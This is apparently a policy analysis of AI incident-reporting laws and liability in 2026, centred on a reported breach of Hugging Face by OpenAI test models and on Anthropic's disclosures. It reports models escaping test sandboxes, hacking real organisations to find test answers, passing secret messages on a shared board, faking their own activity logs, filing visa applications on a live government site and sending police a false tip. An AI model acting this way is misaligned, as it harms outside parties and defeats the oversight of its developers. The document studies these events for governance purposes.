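In the United States, injured patients generally have to prove negligence in court. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send error reports to specialised organisations for analysis and keeps those reports out of most lawsuits, though patients can still obtain their medical records. Hospitals and patients have since disputed how far this protection extends. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of harmful medical incidents, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court held in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* that the federal act did not let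 a hospital withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. The ruling gave patients access to more evidence, but it also meant that nurses filing incident reports could no longer be sure who would read them.

### Why protection worked better for pilots

Pilots can benefit from reporting their own mistakes. In a hypothetical case, a pilot has accidentally broken an altitude rule, and there is a 5% chance that the FAA will hear of it from someone else and impose a suspension that costs the pilot $20,000 in lost pay. Filing a report within 10 days takes perhaps an hour and removes this expected loss of $1,000. The report adds no risk, because the FAA can't use it against the pilot.

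A company that shares cyber threat indicators gets no such reward. Suppose preparing the data costs $50,000 a year in staff time and, without the 2015 act, sharing would add an expected legal cost of $5,000. The act removes the $5,000, but the company still saves $50,000 by not sharing, and it can receive other participants' indicators without contributing any. A company that already thought the legal risk was small therefore had little reason to change what it did.

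Who decides whether to report also matters. A pilot can report to NASA without asking anyone, and ASRS removes the airline's name as well as the pilot's. If ASRS had existed in 1974, one member of the crew that narrowly missed the mountain could have alerted the whole industry. At a company, lawyers, security staff and managers may each be able to block a decision to share threat data.

The difference is probably also partly due to how useful the shared information is to participants. Pilots can learn how a mistake happened by reading another pilot's account, but a security team that receives an internet address with no explanation may not know whether to block it. Participants who get little from a service have less reason to stay, and each departure makes the service less useful to those who remain.

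Distrust of the agency receiving the reports explains less of the decline in cybersecurity reporting than it did of the FAA's difficulty in 1975. The inspector general's reports mention no company that left because it feared CISA would punish it. Some federal agencies worried about who else would see their information, including recipients abroad, and the largest contributor left because of concerns about the security of the transfer. Immunity from lawsuits addresses neither concern. NASA could reassure pilots more easily because it needs a reporter's name only briefly and then returns it.

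## AI incident-reporting laws and the Hugging Face breach

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents. Unlike pilots, who can choose whether to report a mistake to NASA, these developers must report any event that meets the legal threshold. An early test of the laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. California officials concluded that the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold.

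The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that other disclosure rules apply only when an incident has certain consequences. A listed company must tell investors about a cyber incident if it is material, and every state requires companies to notify people when their personal data leaks. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately. However, the practices that federal agencies published that month are voluntary.

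### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of these companies must report critical safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

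The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind is deception, which doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Under the definition quoted in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Each of these phrases is vague. Deception usually implies intention, which is hard to establish in a model, and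 the law gives no measure of how much extra risk is material.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Ordinary reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They only need to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The state Attorney General enforces the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

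The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through an online portal.

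SB 53 keeps developers' reports confidential, but its reporting provisions don't stop the Attorney General from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. A plaintiff couldn't get the report through a public-records request, but could ask the developer for it in discovery. California has separated reporting from enforcement less completely than the FAA did when it handed pilots' reports to NASA. Cal OES receives the reports, but the Attorney General is evidently meant to see them too, since the law lets the Attorney General pass them on.

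### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. An event outside the definition in one state should therefore be outside it in all three, unless officials or courts interpret the words differently.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and the maximum fine will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline led British organisations to contact the regulator about breaches that turned out to be too minor to report. New York is less likely to receive such unnecessary reports because few AI incidents come close to the Act's reporting threshold.

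Illinois passed the newest of the state laws, SB 315, in 2026. It also requires annual independent audits (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*). Akerman, a law firm, compares SB 315 to federal securities law because developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and the state leaves the public to judge what they publish. The comparison works for safety frameworks but not for incident reports, which California does not release to investors and customers.

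### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The systemic-risk category broadly means the most capable models. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Latham & Watkins gives the same maximum for the Act's separate reporting duty on high-risk AI systems.

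An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Lawmakers wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. They added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out but didn't adapt the definition to those models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an article by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, points out that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, many cyberattacks would not count as serious incidents.

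The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines under which serious incidents include "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Under the code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, signatories have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and between two and 15 days for other incidents. Neither document binds the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines and check whether signatories follow the code. It has also drafted detailed guidance on what counts as a serious incident, but Freshfields notes that the draft applies only to high-risk systems.

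The Commission also published a reporting template for general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report doesn't amount to admitting wrongdoing. This protection is weaker than the one pilots have, because it doesn't stop the AI Office from considering the report when deciding whether to impose a fine.

### What happened at Hugging Face

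Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can download. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack in an isolated environment, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

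OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public on 9 July, and a more capable unreleased model. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised its own test was the source.

In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. Nobody was physically hurt, and the financial harm appears to have been limited.

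### Whether OpenAI had to tell California

Without deaths, injuries or enormous damage, the breach could only count as deception. It would have to meet every part of that definition.

| Part of the definition | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Agents faked some of their logs | They may simply have used every available means to complete the task |
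| It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception | The breach happened during a safety test with filters switched off |
| The incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The models attacked a real company without instructions to do so | The harm was far below 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage |

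Arnold and Llerena examined this definition in July and found the answer unclear in all three states. The public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and the later discovery of the faked logs strengthens the case for deception. The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking, which casts doubt on KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

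The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. SB 53 treats serious autonomous cyberattacks as a possible source of catastrophe, and the breach showed that models could carry out an attack without human direction. But Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the harm it could do. If any improvement of this kind were enough, the requirement would exclude very little.

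It is also unclear whether the unreleased model was a "frontier model". LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, notes that it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. The breach might still fall under the law if GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was large enough and took part in the deception.

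On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Snow's conclusion was reasonable on the evidence available that day, though the law's wording doesn't require that conclusion. METR and Redwood published their findings after he spoke, which arguably gave OpenAI a reason to reconsider whether it had a duty to report.

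At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Nobody can check this from public records. Cal OES had published no count of reports by early December 2026. From 1 January 2027, it must produce an annual anonymized summary of reported incidents. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no incident qualified or that companies had failed to report those that did.

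### Why OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Under the Act's definition alone, it probably had no duty to do so, since the breach damaged no physical property and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. But the guidelines and the code of practice suggest that it did have a duty. The guidelines give "cyberattacks" and "(self-)exfiltration" as examples of serious breaches. Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, so Bastians and Herbosch infer that the guidelines cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

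The Act generally applies only to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said it had never intended to release the more capable model. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale during the incident, before the agents got into Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement was enough to trigger the duty to report, and that the report had to cover the unreleased model too. OpenAI might have had no duty to report a similar attack by the unreleased model alone.

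In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

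Euronews reported that by October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

### A narrow threshold or fear of liability

California's narrow reporting threshold explains the missing report better than fear of liability does. OpenAI published an account of the breach, notified the EU and, according to a spokesperson, spoke to law enforcement. A report to Cal OES would have been confidential, so the company disclosed the breach far more widely than SB 53 could have required. A company trying to limit its liability by staying quiet would have had more reason to avoid the public statement than the confidential report.

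OpenAI's openness is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. Investigators might have traced it to OpenAI, and a company that expects to be found out has less to lose by coming forward. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU but filed no formal report on RubyGems. This is consistent with a company disclosing only what others are likely to discover, but also with OpenAI having considered RubyGems less serious, learned of it too late, or read an unclear law narrowly. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference.

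The incentives under SB 53 could still discourage a developer from reporting a doubtful case. For example, a developer might think that staying silent carries a 10% chance of the maximum $1 million fine, for an expected cost of $100,000. It might also think that reporting carries a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $50 million, for an expected cost of $500,000. If it cares only about fines and lawsuits, it will not report.

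The EU's larger fines could reverse that decision. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover risks a fine of up to €300 million, so a 10% chance of the maximum fine costs it €30 million on average. When OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, it knew that the AI Office's enforcement powers would begin within weeks.

American banks overreport partly because they risk very large fines for missing something suspicious. But an AI developer in California needs to report only a few extreme events and risks a fine that a large company could easily afford, so defensive filing is unlikely under the current law.

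Fear of liability may have had more influence on what OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated the incident. Their access covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. A plaintiff or prosecutor would most want to know what a company knew and when, and California's Attorney General had announced an investigation. But OpenAI may also have wanted a quick report or feared revealing its remaining weaknesses to attackers.

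The incidents that companies chose to disclose are also weak evidence of how common fear of liability is. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Those developers may have avoided looking, or may not have thought to look. SB 53 does little about either problem, because its 15-day deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident.

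Matias and Zhang also argue that laws for frontier developers miss much of the danger. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Someone running such a model on their own computer would usually have no duty to report under these laws, however much harm it did.

### No duty to investigate

If the breach had met California's threshold, OpenAI could have complied by submitting a few sentences. LaRoche points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report, but doesn't have to. LawAI adds that the law doesn't authorise Cal OES to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

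Arnold and Llerena list details that officials would need but such a short report would leave out: how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, whether the company had seen similar behaviour before, and what instructions and incentives the models had. The instructions and incentives matter because they affect how likely the behaviour is to happen again outside a test. Without all these details, officials can't easily tell a serious warning from a mistake in one test's setup.

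The EU's rules call for more information but still rely on the company to supply it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the rules don't require an independent outside investigation. It adds that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, companies whose systems were breached and the developers' own announcements.

This is a serious weakness in SB 53, given its purpose. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the reporting system was meant to help the state track the most dangerous events and respond promptly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing the law, describes a strategy of letting companies manage their own risks while the government gathers evidence and checks their claims. It recommends that California ensure it receives enough information about serious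 incidents, and calls the sorting of incident reports one of the state's important early choices. Several of the report's contributors have since joined Cal OES, Anthropic or OpenAI.

SB 53 also gives large developers a reason to investigate less. They must send Cal OES a summary, by default every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law doesn't set a minimum standard for these assessments, so a developer can limit what the state learns by doing fewer of them or making them less thorough. Shavell identified the same problem in liability law, where a company can benefit from not running a test.

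If companies had a duty to investigate incidents, their detailed accounts of what went wrong, and of who knew about it, could be as useful to plaintiffs as Meta's internal research was. Companies would then have a reason to let lawyers edit these accounts, unless the law limited how others could use them.

### Proposals to widen the threshold

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not a model that escapes and harms nobody else. It probably wouldn't cover another incident, which OpenAI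 disclosed in July, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted on the software-sharing site GitHub, unless the model could also have exposed someone's confidential information.

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it, and it opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. OpenAI's change of position may be sincere, but stricter rules could also help it commercially. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says that the cost of monitoring would fall hardest on smaller developers, but that the protections might be necessary anyway.

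LawAI proposes replacing the vague parts of the definition with events developers can observe. Whether or not anyone was harmed, a developer would have to report any case in which a model evaded its controls or attacked a computer system on its own, or in which someone gained access to unreleased weights. It would also have to report near misses that it considered important to public safety, and keep evidence of each incident for five years. Under this proposal, OpenAI would clearly have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

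A clearer reporting threshold would make it harder for a developer to justify silence, but a lower threshold would produce more reports. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the current approach for leaving room to experiment and basing rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. The Hugging Face breach weakens that defence because the models had attacked a real company and the law still did not clearly require a report.

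Newsom has accepted that the definition needs revising. In September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed officials to recommend changes that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those developers had recently reported. The recommendations, published on 18 November, include expanded incident reporting and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

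Newsom had also signed two related bills that September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The executive order gives officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for the independent organisations and until December 2027 to put AB 1405's requirements in place. The bills could give California better ways to check developers' claims, but they don't address the reporting threshold.

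*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that in early December, with a new governor due to take office in January, Newsom planned another order to help state agencies implement new AI safety rules faster. The agencies can prepare, but the Legislature would still have to change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

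## AI companies' disclosures and the investigations that followed in 2026

Most of what the public learned about AI incidents in 2026 came from voluntary company statements, because state laws required so few reports. Anthropic made several such statements between July and October. By the end of October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. If fear of liability discourages AI companies from disclosing incidents, the effect might show in what they published during these months.

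### What Anthropic disclosed

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests for similar escapes. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a model had reached the internet and broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

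Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making models act as their developers intend). Its later accounts were less favourable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, disclosed that models had also used other misconfigured test environments, though without compromising any outside system. Anthropic had no clear legal duty to mention these near misses.

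On 9 September Anthropic called the models' actions in the original incidents misaligned. Its researchers had edited the record of one test to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and the model still attacked. By then the company had searched 481 million transcripts and counted four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

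A further report on 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covered milder behaviour. Models had worked around restrictions on data and submitted forms on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local agencies. One model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. Hoefer explains that when the copy failed to load, the model found the State Department's live site and filed incomplete visa applications there. Another model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

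| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models broke into three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Model sent a false tip to police | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |
| Model filed 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

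The State Department processed none of the applications. The police tip was marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Anthropic called the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

### The White House demand for immediate notice

Anthropic briefed the White House on the October cases, and the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had recently created, responded the same day ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement. In it, the task force called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and said it was "not optional" for AI companies to disclose incidents immediately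 and repair any harm.

The statement did not define an incident, cite a statute or give a deadline in hours. Curi and colleagues point out that it also left penalties and means of enforcement unclear. A developer therefore could not tell whether it had to report every form a model wrongly submitted, or what it risked by not reporting.

The word "fraudulent" may have mattered more to company lawyers than the demand did. Fraud normally requires intent to deceive, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic had any. But a lawyer at another company would have seen that a developer reported its own model's mistakes and officials publicly called them fraud within hours.

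The task force first met formally on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, took on the job of building a system through which AI companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

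Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also helps lead the task force. A company that sends the task force a candid report has to consider that Ferguson's agency is investigating the industry. A similar conflict led the FAA to hand pilots' reports to NASA in 1975.

### The voluntary practices of October

On 16 October the National Security Agency, the standards body NIST and CISA, which runs the federal government's service for sharing cyber threat indicators, published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. The document is much more precise than the White House statement. According to Hoefer, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and compromises the measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside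 the company, but not if the main cause is an outsider's manipulation of the model.

The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one, and they offer companies channels for reporting both. The visa applications seem to meet the agencies' definition of a control incident, although they harmed nobody and fall far below California's reporting threshold.

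The practices ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and write a report afterwards. Hoefer notes that such a report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. Agency guidance cannot stop a court from ordering a company to hand over these records in discovery. Ignoring the guidance also carries some risk, because a plaintiff can cite the recommended practices as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

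### The FTC's investigation

The FTC's investigation was already public when Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported it on 30 September, amid scrutiny of earlier incidents. The October report therefore cannot have started the investigation, although the agency's formal demands came just five days later.

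On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena the agency uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to a source quoted by Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to send demands to other AI organisations. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

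Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned in its securities filing that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The warning shows that Anthropic thought the investigation important enough for investors to know about, though companies list many risks in such filings that never materialise.

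### How a safety statement becomes evidence

The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim or an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something important to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

Suppose a developer tells its customers that it tests new models in sealed environments, and one of them turns out to have been connected to the internet. The claim was false even if everyone at the company believed it. If customers chose the product partly because of that claim, the FTC could call it deceptive. The developer's own incident report might supply the proof, because it would explain what went wrong and when.

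An incident report can also be deceptive. If a company writes that an incident had minimal impact, but internal emails show that its engineers thought otherwise, the FTC can compare the two. This may be why the agency asked for marketing materials as well as incident records, although it has not explained its legal theory.

Deception law tends to favour vague statements. Courts generally treat a boast such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery that no reasonable buyer relies on, whereas a statement such as "our test environments have no internet access" can be proved false. A cautious lawyer would therefore delete the specific statement, even though it is more useful to customers and researchers.

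Saying nothing is legally safer than making a false claim, but it still carries risk. If a company describes a product's benefits but omits a danger that makes the description misleading, the FTC treats this half-truth as deception. Complete silence about a known danger can instead count as unfair. In a 1984 case, the FTC found that International Harvester had known for years that fuel could shoot out of its tractors when someone opened a hot tank, but had not properly warned farmers. The FTC decided that this silence was unfair, though not deceptive, because it caused serious injuries that farmers had no good way to avoid.

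To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. That would be difficult for visa applications that nobody processed, but easier for an intrusion that exposed passwords, if the FTC could treat the organisation that owned the passwords as a consumer.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct and seek penalties if the company breaks it. State governments often have stronger powers, as Meta's loss in New Mexico in March showed. On the same day that the FTC made its demands, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

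Consumer protection law may matter more to AI companies than computer crime law, because a misleading statement about an AI agent's break-in is easier to attribute to a company than the break-in itself. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and when a model acts on its own, there is no obvious person who did this. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break into other people's systems.

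Companies are under pressure to give immediate notice, but a developer that reports within hours may get the facts wrong, and a false early statement could appear in a deception case. Waiting for certainty risks angering the White House. A developer can reduce both risks by reporting quickly and saying very little.

### Looking for a chill

There was no clear drop in disclosures. Anthropic published four accounts in about ten weeks. The last came after the FTC's investigation became public, and in it Anthropic said it wanted to issue such reports more often. Anthropic also kept looking for incidents. Its September search covered about 3,400 times as many records as the July one, which suggests it was not trying to avoid finding them. But that search finished before the FTC investigation became public, so it shows little about how the investigation affected Anthropic.

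Notice did become somewhat slower. Anthropic took three days to contact the affected organisations after identifying the intrusions in July, and roughly one to two weeks to tell the State Department in the autumn. Legal review could explain the difference, but so could the number of agencies involved or the lower urgency of incidents that exposed nobody's data.

The October report was also vaguer than the July post, which described each intrusion, named two of the three models and promised a lightly redacted transcript of one test. In October Anthropic grouped the cases into categories and acknowledged giving less detail than it otherwise would. It said the organisations had asked not to be named, and that more detail could expose weaknesses in their systems. The second reason is a good one when the flaw is in a live government website. The July post also withheld the organisations' names,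 so the main change is that the public learned less about each case, and a lawyer worried about the FTC might have recommended the same cuts.

This evidence suggests that fear of liability reduced Anthropic's disclosures at most slightly. Anthropic is a poor guide to other developers, because it has published more about its incidents than most, and companies that say little are harder to study. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The delay is equally consistent with fear of liability and with embarrassment.

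The period after 14 October is the better test, because companies knew by then what the FTC wanted. A researcher would need to compare similar incidents before and after the FTC's demands, measuring how long each company took to notify those affected and how much it revealed about the cause. Counting later disclosures would not be enough, because the count also depends on how many incidents happen and how hard companies look for them.

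The demands could even encourage some disclosure. A company that must give the FTC its incident records gains less by hiding those incidents from the public, although disclosing them may still alert private plaintiffs. The demands do much less to encourage companies to look for undiscovered incidents, because a company that expects investigators to ask for every record it creates has a reason to create fewer.

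### Other reasons to be open

Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI came forward, but discovery by victims explains less about why Anthropic came forward. The organisations Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, and one of the visa applications had been in a government system since May. But by then journalists and officials were asking every developer about escaped models, so Anthropic may have expected somebody to find the incidents eventually.

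Reputation probably mattered too. Anthropic presents itself as unusually serious about safety, and in its July post it compared its own incidents favourably with OpenAI's. It stressed that it had found the incidents through its own review, that its models had used an open connection instead of a new software flaw, and that the newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real. These points may all be correct, but they are also good publicity. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its findings and urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. Once two leading companies had done so, a third that refused would have looked evasive.

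Anthropic's coming share sale gave it a financial reason to disclose incidents. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that omits an important fact from the document it files for a public share sale can be liable to the buyers, even if the omission was innocent. Publishing an incident beforehand costs far less than having shareholders learn of it after the price has fallen. The incentive is weaker at a very large company such as Google, whose value would hardly be affected by a test model's minor intrusion.

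Anthropic also needed the government's goodwill after the June export controls, and it had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord ten days before the October report. A company in that position might disclose an embarrassing incident to officials even if its lawyers preferred to wait.

Fear of liability may have been present all along but weaker than these motives. Anthropic's openness in 2026 therefore doesn't show how a developer would behave without the prospect of a share sale and a competitor's example.

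### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can also fear their employer. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the information they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

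On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had allegedly mishandled.

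The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, but he gave no further details. He said "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni believes the company dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

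An outsider cannot tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages, and both explanations could be partly true. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including how its unreleased models work and where its defences are weak, and an employee allowed to brief an evaluator may still have to withhold some information. But OpenAI had also asked METR not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, so it had an interest in controlling what METR learned.

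The three said they feared that what OpenAI told people inside and outside the company about the dismissals had made employees less willing to disagree openly about safety. They are in a dispute with their former employer and offered no count of colleagues who had stopped raising concerns, but their fear is plausible. An employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, but doesn't know exactly what they did, may share less with METR than the policy permits, even if the dismissals were justified.

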